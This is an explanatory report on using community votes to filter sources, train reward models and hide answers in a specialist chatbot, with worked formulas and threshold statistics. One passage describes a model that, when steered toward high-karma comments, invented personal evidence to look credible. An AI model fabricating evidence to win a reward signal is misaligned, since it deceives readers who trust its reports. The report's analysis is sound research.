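# Community voting as a training and filtering signal for a specialist chatbot, and how removal by downvote goes wrong

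## How a community's votes can steer a chatbot

A domain chatbot answers questions on a single subject, such as tax law, a programming language or the safety of artificial intelligence. Most run on a general-purpose large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The operators connect the model to a library of sources they trust. Many also let users rate answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or with forum-style arrows and a running total. A community that runs a chatbot for its own subject can use those votes to decide which sources the chatbot uses, train the model, pick between drafts, or remove answers from the page.

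This report uses AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, as its running example. People in the field have built several such chatbots and argued publicly about how to use votes in them. Much of the field's discussion takes place on LessWrong, a forum whose members vote posts and comments up or down and call the resulting score karma. In spring 2023, a LessWrong member offered $5,000 for a chatbot that could talk newcomers through the subject, and three students at McGill University responded with AlignmentSearch. The team behind AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to outsiders, then built its own chatbot on AlignmentSearch and announced it in a launch post, *AI Safety Chatbot*.

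### From question to answer

Both chatbots use a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Before anyone asks a question, a script collects articles and splits them into short passages, which are about 220 tokens each in AlignmentSearch (a token is a word or part of one). A separate model turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the system converts it in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest. It puts those passages, the question, and instructions on how to cite into a prompt, the text that the LLM receives. The LLM writes an answer from that material, and the page shows it with links to the sources. This method makes the LLM less likely to make things up, but it still happens. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* (Stampy is the chatbot's nickname)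 warns that the model will sometimes do so and tells readers to check the links when in doubt.

Unlike retrieval, fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that text resembling the examples becomes more likely. AISafety.info considered doing this with the answers its human contributors had written.

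A reward model is a separate model that learns from past ratings to predict how people would rate an answer to a question. Once trained, it can score answers that no person has read, so a few thousand votes can determine how millions of answers are scored, and any flaws in the votes affect those scores too.

A display threshold is the score, usually upvotes minus downvotes, at which a system starts or stops showing an answer to users. Stack Overflow's *Answer Assistant* (2025) describes a trial of one on a few of the Stack Exchange network's question-and-answer sites. An LLM drafted an answer that only moderators and users with some reputation on the site could see. The answer became public if enough of them verified it and it had more upvotes than downvotes. Users needed only 50 reputation points to take part, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*.

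Answers in that trial stayed hidden until votes released them. Under removal by downvote, an answer is public until its score falls too low. The difference matters most when hardly anyone votes, which is common. Answers that nobody looks at, good or bad, stay hidden under the Stack Exchange rule and stay public under removal by downvote.

### Four uses of a vote

**Filtering the source library.** From the start, AlignmentSearch excluded LessWrong posts with negative karma from its source library, to make the chatbot less likely to repeat foolishness. A commenter on the launch suggested also leaving out posts with few upvotes. This remained a suggestion, though the builders replied that they were looking into curation and wanted to test weights that would favour good sources. Negative karma means that the members who voted disliked a post on balance, whereas a low upvote count may only mean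 that few people read it, which is normal for a technical post on a narrow question.

Either rule also adopts the forum's preferences. According to the notes for StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, the library behind the AISafety.info chatbot, LessWrong posts overemphasize doom and existential risk. Karma from the same readers is unlikely to correct that bias and could make it worse.

Filtering out a post affects every user whose question would have drawn on it, and none of them can tell that anything is missing. The operator can easily reverse this by restoring the post and indexing it again. The post also stays on LessWrong, where members keep reading and voting on it, so a filter that is rerun every month can pick up changes in their votes.

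**Making training data.** The developer converts votes into examples, by one of several methods, and uses them to fine-tune the chatbot or train a reward model. This affects answers for all users and on all questions, including questions nobody voted on. Users can't see what the votes changed because they have no answer from the model without vote training to compare with. This use of votes is also the hardest to reverse. Removing the effect of one bad vote from the weights is impractical, so the developer has to return to an earlier copy of the model and train again without that vote.

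**Choosing among drafts.** The chatbot writes several answers, a scoring model predicts how the community would vote on each, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. An operator can switch this off at any time with no lasting effect on the chatbot. But users never see a draft that the scoring model wrongly rejects, so they can't cast the votes that would have revealed the mistake.

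The most detailed proposal of this kind in the AI-safety community came from Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist and LessWrong member, and was for comments on unfinished essays rather than a question-answering service. Gwern's *Virtual Comments* grew out of a conversation in August 2024 about how LessWrong might use LLMs. Gwern suggested fine-tuning a model on all of the forum's posts and comments, with their karma attached, and having it write the comments that particular members would be likely to make on a draft. Gwern doubted that asking the model for high-karma comments would produce good ones in one pass, and suggested placing the karma after the comment in the training data instead. The model would then write a comment and predict its karma, and the software would discard comments with low predictions before the author saw them. Authors could vote on the rest, and the downvoted ones would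 go back into fine-tuning with low karma attached.

A later addition to the same page describes a problem. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong had shown Gwern what a model produced when asked for high-karma comments, and the comments often contained invented evidence. On a forum that prizes evidence, a comment saying that the writer has tried some method a hundred times and it never worked will score well, provided it is true. The model has learned what such comments look like but has no experiences to report, so it makes one up. Gwern concluded that asking for high karma might do no better than sampling scores at random. The observation is based on some sample outputs, without a count of how often this happened. But the same problem could arise wherever voters reward the signs of good evidence, because a model steered toward high scores can produce those signs without having the evidence.

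A member of the LessWrong team replied to the proposal that the team was already experimenting internally with something similar. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* announces a different public release, an editor in which authors can give an AI assistant access to a draft so that it can leave comments and suggest edits. The announcement mentions neither simulated members nor a filter on predicted karma. The automatic threshold it describes is based on a detector's estimate of whether an LLM wrote a post, not on votes.

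**Removal after publication** is possible only when the system stores answers and shows them again, as a question-and-answer site does, or as a chatbot does when it keeps a shared page for each common question. A chatbot that writes a new reply in each private conversation has nothing to remove, since the one person concerned has already read it. Removal hides the answer from people who come later, after the people who voted it down have already seen it. A moderator can easily restore the answer, since the text still exists. But if ordinary readers can no longer see it, they can't vote it back up, and the score that hid it stays the same.

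### Three kinds of vote

The word "vote" also covers several different acts, and the uses above do not all run on the same one.

A private thumb is a rating that a user gives to an answer in their own conversation. Users can't see each other's ratings, so they can't be swayed by them. But each answer has only one reader, so it gets at most one vote and usually none. That is too little to judge a single answer, but votes pooled across many answers can be enough to judge a policy for writing them, such as a prompt. The AISafety.info team planned to use thumbs this way in an A/B test, in which the software would give some users answers written under one prompt and other users answers written under another, and the developers would compare the shares of thumbs-up. The AlignmentSearch builders had the same plan.

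How well such a test works depends on how many people vote. MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers, launched an LLM feature called AI Explain in June 2023 and kept it live for 65 hours. In that time 24,132 visitors generated 44,229 answers and voted on 3.34% of them, giving roughly 1,480 votes, of which 68.9% were favourable. If a developer had split those votes evenly between two prompts, the difference in approval would have had a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, so a ten-point gap would have been detectable. A small community's chatbot that gives 1,000 answers and gets votes at the same rate collects 33. The margin is then more than 30 points, so the test can detect a worse prompt only if its approval is far lower.

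The AISafety.info team planned to add thumbs ratings to its chatbot, but there is little sign that it did. In the comments under the launch post, thumbs with a text box were still on the developers' to-do list, and the team said that it logged conversations but had no process for finding feedback in them. Its form for reporting faults, *Stampy Chatbot Issues*, requires users to give an email address and copy in their question, the answer and the citations by hand. *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, a set of notes on screen recordings of chatbot sessions from June to early August 2024, covers formatting faults, attempts to trick the chatbot and what people asked, but never mentions a rating.

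With a public tally, by contrast, many people vote on the same text, and each can see the score so far. LessWrong karma and Stack Exchange scores work this way. A single answer can collect enough votes to be judged on its own, which is why removal by downvote nearly always relies on a public tally. But the votes are no longer independent, because someone who sees an answer at −4 reads it with that score in mind.

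In a side-by-side choice, the user sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This produces a preference pair, which is commonly used to train reward models. An advantage of this format is that a hard or irritating question affects both answers equally, so it doesn't bias the comparison. But the choice only ranks the two answers against each other, so it can't support a display threshold by itself, since the winner may still be wrong and the loser may be good. One commenter on the original bounty suggested collecting such preferences on AI-safety answers, to study how well models help with the subject and to train better ones, but this too was only an idea.

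### Why a community would want votes at all

The case for votes is strongest when they are compared with other ways of collecting feedback. Voting takes a second, while writing a useful report through the AISafety.info form takes minutes, and somebody then has to read it. Watching two months of recordings takes far longer and produces only one person's impressions. The number of votes grows with use, at least in principle, and the votes come from people with real questions, so they cover what users ask rather than what a developer thought to test. In a specialist community, some of the voters will also know the subject better than any rater a company could hire by the hour.

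That last advantage holds for LessWrong posts more than for a beginners' chatbot. The sincere questions in the 2024 recordings came from people such as a games programmer in Cape Town who was considering a move into AI safety, and someone in São Paulo who wondered why a superintelligent AI would not simply rewrite its own objective. They could judge whether a reply was clear, but they were asking because they didn't know the right answer.

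A downvote can be justified without showing what went wrong. The person who watched the recordings traced nearly all of the chatbot's odd replies to one software bug that put the user's latest question into the summary of the conversation so far. Users who got those replies would have had good reason to downvote them, but fine-tuning on such votes would have trained the model to compensate for a bug elsewhere in the program, and hiding the replies would have left the bug in place. In another session, a question about whether AI will kill everyone returned an error message, and a downvote there would have been a response to a server problem.

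A net score of −2 on an answer about extinction could come from two researchers who noticed that it misquoted a paper, or from two readers who disliked its conclusion. A display threshold treats both cases the same. Whether a community should let votes remove answers depends on how often, and under what conditions, a low score shows that an answer is bad.

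## Turning archived votes into training data

A new chatbot has no votes on its own answers, but a community that has run a forum for years has thousands of votes on answers that people wrote. A developer can train on that archive before the chatbot has any users. The developer first has to turn each score, such as "+12", into a label and pick a loss function, a formula for how far the model's output is from that label. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the loss smaller. Four ways of converting scores are common, and the choice between them can change which answer counts as best.

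Take an invented question on a site like Stack Exchange, "Why would an AI resist being switched off?", with three answers:

| Answer | Time after the question | Upvotes | Downvotes | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl: "You can always pull the plug" | 10 minutes | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Ana: a short, clear explanation | 1 hour | 13 | 1 | +12 |
| Ben: a longer explanation with sources | 3 days | 5 | 0 | +5 |

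In the formulas, "log" is the natural logarithm and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, and σ(t) is close to 1 when t is large and positive.

### Four conversions

**Keeping the answers above a score.** The developer picks a cutoff, throws away every answer below it, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The loss for each remaining answer is

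loss = −log P(answer | question)

where P is the probability that the model would write exactly that answer to that question. With a cutoff of +3, Ana's and Ben's answers stay in and count equally. Carl's disappears, so the model gets two examples to copy and no sign that anyone disliked the third.

OpenAI used a filter like this to choose the training data for GPT-2, an early language model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and kept only links with at least 3 karma, because it wanted better documents than an unfiltered crawl of the web would give. GPT-2 learned to predict the next word on the resulting 8 million pages. OpenAI described karma only as a rough sign that other users found a link interesting, "whether educational or funny", so a page could pass the filter without being accurate.

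**Predicting the upvote.** Here the developer trains a classifier, a model that reads a question and an answer and outputs p, the probability that a vote on that answer will be an upvote. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −[v log p + (1 − v) log(1 − p)]

where v is 1 for an upvote and 0 for a downvote. If the classifier outputs 0.8, an upvote costs it 0.22 and a downvote costs 1.61, so confident mistakes are expensive. Over all the votes on one answer, the total is lowest when p equals the share of upvotes. That is 0.93 for Ana, 1.00 for Ben and 0.25 for Carl, which puts Ben ahead of Ana on the strength of five votes. A real classifier shares its weights across thousands of answers and won't match each share exactly, but the votes pull it in that direction.

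This conversion requires separate counts of upvotes and downvotes. If an archive has only net scores, the developer has to devise a yes-or-no label. *KARMA* (2026), which trains a reward model on Reddit, labels a comment as rewarding if its score is at least 40% of the score of the comment it replies to, so that large communities don't get all the positive labels. A chatbot's own users can also supply the label directly. Meta, for example, trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart reaction. Such a model outputs a probability for a single answer, which an operator can compare with a display threshold.

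**Comparing two answers.** The developer pairs up answers to the same question and marks the one with the higher score as the winner. A reward model gives each answer a number r, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

P(Ana's answer beats Carl's) = σ(r(Ana) − r(Carl))

The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner:

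loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Three answers make three pairs. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores Ana's answer 0.5, Ben's 1.0 and Carl's 0.2. The loss is 0.97 for Ana over Ben, 0.55 for Ana over Carl, and 0.37 for Ben over Carl. The first pair produces the strongest correction, which raises Ana's score and lowers Ben's. But Ana's answer had three more days to collect votes, so that correction may have nothing to do with what either of them wrote.

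Pairs also discard the size of the gap, so 12 against 5 counts the same as 6 against 5. *VPO* (2024) restores some of this information by using the two vote scores to set the model's target probability. Pairs alone can't support a display threshold because the formula uses only differences, so adding 100 to all three numbers leaves every loss unchanged.

The trained reward model can then be used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the chatbot's original behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the chatbot itself and needs no separate reward model.

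**Learning from unpaired labels.** Many votes, private thumbs among them, don't come in pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method that needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose theory of how people perceive gains and losses inspired it. The method starts from a measure of how much training has changed the probability of an answer:

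r = log [P(answer | question) now / P(answer | question) before training]

The loss then depends on the label:

good answer: loss = w × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

bad answer: loss = w × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

The baseline z estimates how far the model has moved overall from its starting point. With this baseline, making all text of a certain kind more likely doesn't lower the loss, so the model has to learn what is specific to the good answers. The setting β, often 0.1, controls how quickly the loss levels off, and w is a weight.

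With a cutoff of zero, Ana's and Ben's answers count as good and Carl's counts as bad. At the start, r and z are both 0, so with w at 1 each answer has a loss of 0.5. If r for Ana's answer rises to 10 while z stays at 0, its loss falls to 0.27. The model is then about 22,000 times as likely to write her exact answer as it was at the start. For an answer of 200 tokens, this takes an increase of only about 5% in each token's probability.

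In a community where downvotes are rare, the weights would give a few mistaken downvotes a large effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that the good answers together count for between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. In an archive with ten good answers for every bad one, each bad answer then gets roughly seven to ten times the weight of a good one.

KTO offers some protection against this. As r becomes very large or very negative, the loss flattens out and the example has almost no influence on training. If an answer is labelled "bad" but the model still gives it a high probability, KTO more or less ignores it, which is what a developer would want if the label was a mistake. The flattening won't help much when voters repeat the same mistake, because the model can then learn it as a pattern. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that KTO can also ignore examples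 that are hard but necessary. They also prove that when people disagree about two answers, DPO can in some cases leave the model more likely to write the one the minority preferred, while a KTO update with equal weights favours the majority's choice, which is an advantage for a community only when the majority is right.

In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters (weights), as judged by GPT-4. On a set of school maths problems, replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score from 40.0% to 53.5%, though the feedback in that test came from an AI rater. KTO still beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. These experiments tested how well KTO uses labels, so they don't settle how a forum should produce them. Much of the training data consisted of preference pairs, and the researchers labelled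 every winner good and every loser bad, an assumption they call naive. For data with scores, they suggest setting a cutoff between good and bad and giving extreme scores more weight.

So the ranking of Ana and Ben depends on how the votes are converted into training data. The score filter and KTO with a cutoff rank them equally, the classifier slightly favours Ben, and the pairs rank Ana first.

### Older answers and busier threads

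An answer's net score depends on both how much readers liked it and how many people read it. An answer in a busy thread collects more votes than an equally good one in a quiet thread. Comparing answers only within a thread corrects for this, but early answers still have more time to collect votes and are there when the question gets most of its attention.

The best-known correction for the advantage of earlier comments is in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), built by Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues. It contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums on subjects such as cooking, physics and legal advice. It includes a pair only if the later comment scored higher, because extra time on the page can't explain that result. When the earlier comment scored higher, nobody can tell whether readers preferred it or simply saw it first.

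For the invented question, the rule keeps the pairs Ana over Carl and Ben over Carl, because the winner came later in both. It drops Ana over Ben, the pair with the largest loss in the earlier calculation and also the most doubtful.

Under this rule, the first comment in a thread can lose a pair but never win one, however good it is. If a community's experts tend to answer quickly, its best answers would appear only on the losing side. Even without timestamps, the model could learn to favour features of late comments, such as greater length or references to earlier comments.

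SHP's minimum score matters more for removal by downvote. The dataset includes only comments with a score of at least 2, and a Reddit comment starts at 1, so every comment in it has more upvotes than downvotes. Carl's answer would be excluded, which would leave no pairs from this question. A model trained on SHP learns to tell liked comments from better-liked ones. Its training data contains no comments that readers disliked on balance, so its accuracy on SHP doesn't measure how well it would pick out answers to hide. When Ethayarajh and colleagues later used SHP in the KTO experiments, even the comments they labelled bad had more upvotes than downvotes.

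The dataset's builders report that a model with about 3 billion parameters picks the preferred comment 72–73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranges from 65% to 80% across forums, and it drops when the model is trained on one subject, such as cooking, and tested on an unrelated one, such as cars. A community with a large enough archive of its own therefore has an advantage. *PrefPalette* took this approach in 2025, with about 10,000 pairs from each of 680 Reddit forums.

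Controlling for timing doesn't make scores easy to explain. *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (2017) paired Reddit picture posts from close together in time and asked people which had scored higher. In one pair, 83% chose a cute rabbit, which had scored 10, over an out-of-focus duck, which had scored 115. SHP's builders acknowledge that their correction doesn't remove the influence of Reddit's public scores, since a high score attracts more upvotes. They add that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources. SHP is still in use, for example in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

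### An early attempt on Stack Overflow

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, carried out the whole process on a specialist subject, from archived scores to a retrained model. Their results are now mainly of historical interest because their model, the 125-million-parameter version of GPT Neo from 2021, is tiny by later standards. But a community that tried the same thing today would face many of the same choices.

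One study used Python programming questions from Stack Overflow, keeping only those on how to use a software library. It also excluded every question or answer that contained code, links or images, because the researchers had no good way to grade generated code. This left 6,946 training examples.

They built two reward models. For the regression model, they divided each answer's votes by the number of answers to the question, trimmed extreme values, rescaled the result and trained the model to predict it. Before trimming, Ana, Ben and Carl would get 4, 1.67 and −0.67. For the contrastive model, they replaced each score v with log₂(1 + v) rounded up, and added a point if the asker had accepted the answer. They gave every answer with a negative score −1. Ana would get 4, Ben 3 and Carl −1. They then used the Bradley-Terry loss to compare each answer with the best one for its question.

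The contrastive set had only 1,804 real comparisons, so the researchers had their own fine-tuned model write 6,872 extra answers. Most of these answers were useless or wrong, so the researchers gave them random scores around −0.5 for the regression model. The two reward models reached 93% and 95% accuracy on validation data, compared with 72–73% on SHP. The extra answers probably explain much of the difference, because it is easier to tell a Stack Overflow user's answer from a very weak language model's than to tell a good answer from a better one.

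Reinforcement learning was stable with the regression model. With the contrastive model it never settled, and the chatbot began to produce repeated words and incoherent sentences, even though that reward model had the higher validation accuracy. The researchers therefore reported results only for the regression version. They compared it with the original small model, a copy fine-tuned on the answers without votes, and a GPT Neo with 2.7 billion parameters and no extra training. Higher is better in every column:

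| Model | SacreBLEU | Rouge-1 | Rouge-2 | BertScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, original | 0.0433 | 0.1816 | 0.0233 | 0.9420 |
| 125M, fine-tuned on answers | 0.0484 | 0.1903 | 0.0237 | 0.9483 |
| 125M, fine-tuned, then trained on votes | 0.0489 | 0.1884 | 0.0230 | 0.9493 |
| 2.7B, original | 0.0455 | 0.1906 | 0.0275 | 0.9417 |

The small model with vote training beat a model more than twenty times its size on two measures and lost on the other two. The researchers call their performance comparable. Comparing the second and third rows is more informative, because it shows that most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on the answers. Adding the votes raised two measures slightly and lowered the other two.

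None of these measures can show whether an answer was right. SacreBLEU and Rouge count the words and phrases that a generated answer shares with a reference answer, here one from Stack Overflow, and BertScore measures how similar the two are in meaning. A wrong answer that shares the reference's wording can therefore score higher than a correct answer worded differently. The measures hardly agreed with one another, and the two reward models hardly agreed either, although both were trained on Stack Overflow votes.

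The researchers checked answers to 100 questions by hand and marked each as useful or not. They used those marks to test how well each measure ranked useful answers near the top, but didn't report which chatbot gave more useful answers. So the study doesn't show whether training on votes made the chatbot more helpful.

### Citations as a community's verdict

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses citations instead of votes. The team collected 2.1 million preprints and built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same subfield with similar dates. The winner in each pair had at least eight more citations than the other paper, and the gap was at least 30% of the winner's total. A model called Scientific Judge reads the two titles and abstracts, reasons in writing, and picks a paper. Training rewards it when it picks the one with more citations.

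The researchers showed the model each test pair twice, in both orders, and counted it as correct only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. On 1,000 new pairs, training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 81.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. It also improved on pairs of papers by the same academic, so it wasn't just recognising famous names or departments.

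Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge as a reward model to train Scientific Thinker, which proposes research ideas. Three other LLMs preferred its ideas to those of the same model before training 81.5% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the citation data. The three LLMs compared ideas by predicting which would have "a higher citation count", the same prediction the reward model had made during training. The researchers list as a limitation that nobody carried out any of the ideas.

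Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the citations it can expect over time, so by their definition, predicting citations comes close to judging quality. Their best evidence is that the judge's skill carried over to peer review. Given pairs of conference submissions, it picked the one that reviewers had rated higher 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8%. Reviewers read and grade the paper, so their ratings are closer to a judgement of quality than citations are. But the pairs came from the top and bottom tenth of submissions, where the differences are easiest to see. The judge also got better at predicting Altmetric scores, which count attention in the news and on social media, with accuracy rising from 78.1% to 86.3%. Tong and colleagues say that this score measures attention and not scientific quality. A model that had learned which topics and claims attract notice would improve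 on all of these tests.

The study shows that a model can learn to predict how a research community will receive papers, including ones the model has never seen. It doesn't show that the community is right. Forum votes are probably an even weaker signal than citations, because a citation comes from someone who has written and signed a paper on a related subject, while anyone with an account can vote in a second.

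### How much votes reveal about correctness

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained on votes can recognise correct answers. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with the Bradley-Terry loss, each on 800,000 pairs from a different site. They then gave each copy pairs of answers to problems in areas such as maths, science and coding, where one answer was right and the other wrong. The copy trained on Stack Exchange votes picked the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 59.4% for Reddit, 57.7% for Quora and 50% for guessing.

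So votes contain some information about correctness, but not much at that scale. More data and larger models helped. With 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, a 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily on all six tests of this type, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length. They were right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer but only 57% when voters had preferred the shorter one, though accuracy on the shorter ones rose slowly with training. A small community has neither 15 million pairs nor the budget for a 72-billion-parameter reward model, so its model is more likely to keep favoring longer answers.

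The votes can serve as a first training step, followed by a smaller set of expert judgements. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter models on about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, after first training one of them on the Stack Exchange votes. On a set of maths problems, that model picked the correct solution 77.2% of the time, against 69.9% for the other. *LLUMI* (2026), a system that drafts supportive replies to people with mental-health problems, is similarly trained first on Reddit scores, then on pairs made from those scores, and finally on human evaluations.

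The expert judgements are also needed for testing. If a developer tests the model on votes held back from the archive, a high score means that the model agrees with the voters. Voters sometimes upvote wrong answers, and the model then gets credit for choosing them too. To find out whether an answer is correct, somebody has to run the code, look up the source or ask a person who knows the subject.

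## How often a downvote threshold hides a good answer by chance

Removal by downvote can hide a good answer even when most voters would upvote good answers and downvote bad ones, because the first few votes may happen to come from the minority who dislike it. With a threshold of −3, three such voters in a row are enough to hide an answer that most of the community would have upvoted.

### The chance of ever reaching the threshold

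Let p be the chance that a vote is an upvote and q = 1 − p the chance that it is a downvote. The score starts at 0, and each vote moves it up or down by one point. This is the gambler's ruin problem, named after a gambler who wins or loses one dollar a round and may go broke. According to LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin*, Abraham de Moivre published a solution in 1711.

It helps to start with a drop of one point. Let h be the chance that the score ever falls one point below where it is now, and consider the next vote:

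- With chance q it is a downvote, and the score has fallen.
- With chance p it is an upvote. The score then has to fall two points, one after the other, which has chance h × h.

Adding the two cases gives

h = q + p h²

This equation has two solutions, h = 1 and h = q/p. When p is above one half, the second is correct, which can be shown from the chance that the score falls within the first n votes. Before any votes, this chance is 0. If it is at most q/p for n votes, then for n + 1 votes it is at most q + p(q/p)², which equals q/p. The chance therefore never exceeds q/p, however many votes come in, so h cannot be 1. When p is one half or less, h is 1, and the score is certain to fall eventually.

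A drop of k points is k one-point drops in a row, so

P(score ever reaches −k) = (q/p)ᵏ = ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ

Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, gets the same formula by setting an upper limit on the gambler's winnings and then letting that limit grow without end. For a display threshold, it gives these chances of hiding an answer:

| Voters who approve | Threshold −1 | Threshold −3 | Threshold −5 |
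|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 67% | 30% | 13% |
| 70% | 43% | 8% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 25% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 11% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

A threshold of −3 is unlikely to hide an answer that nearly everyone likes, but it is much more likely to hide one that divides readers. On a subject like AI risk, the answers that divide readers may include some of the most useful ones.

When most answers are good, a downvote threshold can hide more good answers than bad ones. In a hypothetical library of 100 answers, 80 are good and have 60% approval, and 20 are bad and have 40% approval. With unlimited voting, a threshold of −3 hides all 20 bad answers and about 24 good ones. A threshold of −5 still hides about 11 good answers.

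### Few votes, and votes that influence each other

The formula assumes that voting never stops. With a limited number of votes, the threshold hides fewer good answers, but it also misses more bad ones:

| Chance that a threshold of −3 has hidden the answer | After 3 votes | After 10 votes | After 20 votes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer (60% approve) | 6% | 17% | 23% | 30% |
| Bad answer (40% approve) | 22% | 57% | 79% | 100% |

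In every column, the bad answer is about 3.4 times as likely as the good one to have been hidden. This is because any series of votes that ends at −3 has three more downvotes than upvotes. If each upvote is paired with a downvote, the pairs are equally likely for both answers, so only the three leftover downvotes help tell them apart. Each is 1.5 times as likely for the bad answer, and 1.5³ is about 3.4. So in this example, an answer that reaches −3 after 23 votes is no more likely to be bad than one that gets there after three.

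An answer can take a long time to collect three votes. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 users of a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The users rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%. At that rate, an answer would need 500 readings to get three votes. An answer with 40% approval needs 15 votes on average to fall to a score of −3, which would take 2,500 readings.

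The formula also assumes that votes are independent and equally likely to be upvotes, which is unlikely when voters can see the score. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports that a single random downvote sharply reduced a Reddit comment's chance of a high score. Even a mild effect matters. If 60% of voters upvote an answer while its score is zero or higher, but only 50% do while its score is negative, its chance of ever reaching −3 is 40%, compared with 30% if the upvote rate stayed at 60%.

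Self-selected voting causes a different problem, because p is then the approval rate among voters, which may be well below the rate among all readers.

### How little three downvotes prove

A confidence interval shows how far three downvotes and no upvotes support the conclusion that most readers dislike an answer. It is a range of approval rates that fit the votes reasonably well, and a 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time.

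The Wilson interval, published in 1927, suits small numbers of votes. It contains every approval rate r that satisfies

|observed share of upvotes − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

where n is the number of votes. With no upvotes, the observed share is 0, and the highest rate that satisfies the condition is

r = 1.96²/(n + 1.96²)

After three straight downvotes, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for an answer's approval rate is 3.84/6.84, or 56%, so the votes are still compatible with an answer that most voters would approve. A fourth downvote lowers the upper end to 49%.

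A net score of −3 is never low enough to put the whole interval below 50%, however many votes produced it. The score would have to be lower than −1.96 × √n, where n is the number of votes, which means −8 for an answer with 16 votes and −20 for one with 100.

Net scores have a similar fault when a site uses them for ranking. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, compares an item with 600 positive and 400 negative ratings to one with 5,500 and 4,500. The first has 60% approval and a net score of 200. The second has only 55% approval but a net score of 1,000, so it ranks higher.

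The Wilson interval uses only the votes on one answer, although the operator usually knows how the chatbot's other answers have done. A prior puts that knowledge into the estimate. Miller (2012), in *Bayesian Average Ratings*, recommends this approach for items with only a handful of ratings. If voters have approved 80% of the chatbot's past answers, the operator might use a prior called Beta(8,2), which works like eight upvotes and two downvotes that every new answer receives in advance. After three real downvotes, the estimated approval rate is

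8/(8 + 2 + 3) = 8/13, or about 62%

Under this prior, there is still an 81% chance that most voters would approve the answer.

That result depends heavily on how much weight the prior has. An average of 80% could come from a chatbot whose every answer pleases about 80% of voters, or from one that pleases nearly everyone with four answers in five and nearly no one with the fifth. For the second chatbot, a prior worth one vote, Beta(0.8, 0.2), fits better, and three downvotes reduce the estimate to 20%. To find out which kind of chatbot it has, the operator has to look at answers that already have plenty of votes.

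### Which text the votes are about

The calculations so far assume that many people vote on the same text, as on a forum, but a chatbot's newly written answers usually have only one reader each.

Asking for more feedback doesn't solve this. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which 11 users of a specialist AI system were asked for feedback after each completed analysis. They sent 96 responses from 111 conversations, a far higher rate than at Google. But each response was about a different analysis, so no analysis collected enough votes to judge it by. The operator has to pool votes across texts, and each way of doing so can assign blame wrongly.

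Votes can be grouped by cached answer, which the chatbot stores and shows again when someone asks a similar question. All the votes then apply to the same words, so this comes closest to the forum case. *MemBoost* (2026) notes the risk that the system returns an answer to a different question that only looks similar. A downvote may then mean that the answer was wrong for this user, although it was right for the person who first asked.

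*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) tests several systems that reuse answers. One reused a cached answer whenever a new question's similarity to an earlier one was above 0.97, out of a maximum of 1. In its worst run, about 5% of all queries got a wrong answer from the cache.

Even stored answers often have too little evidence. Another system in the study, vCache, judged each stored answer separately and reused it only after at least four checks of whether it suited a new question. In 33–64% of its decisions, the closest stored answer had fewer than four checks. These checks ran automatically whenever the system asked the LLM for a new answer, so they were probably much more plentiful than votes would be. In one set of web searches, 30% of queries had no paraphrase in the data, so no cache could have pooled evidence for them.

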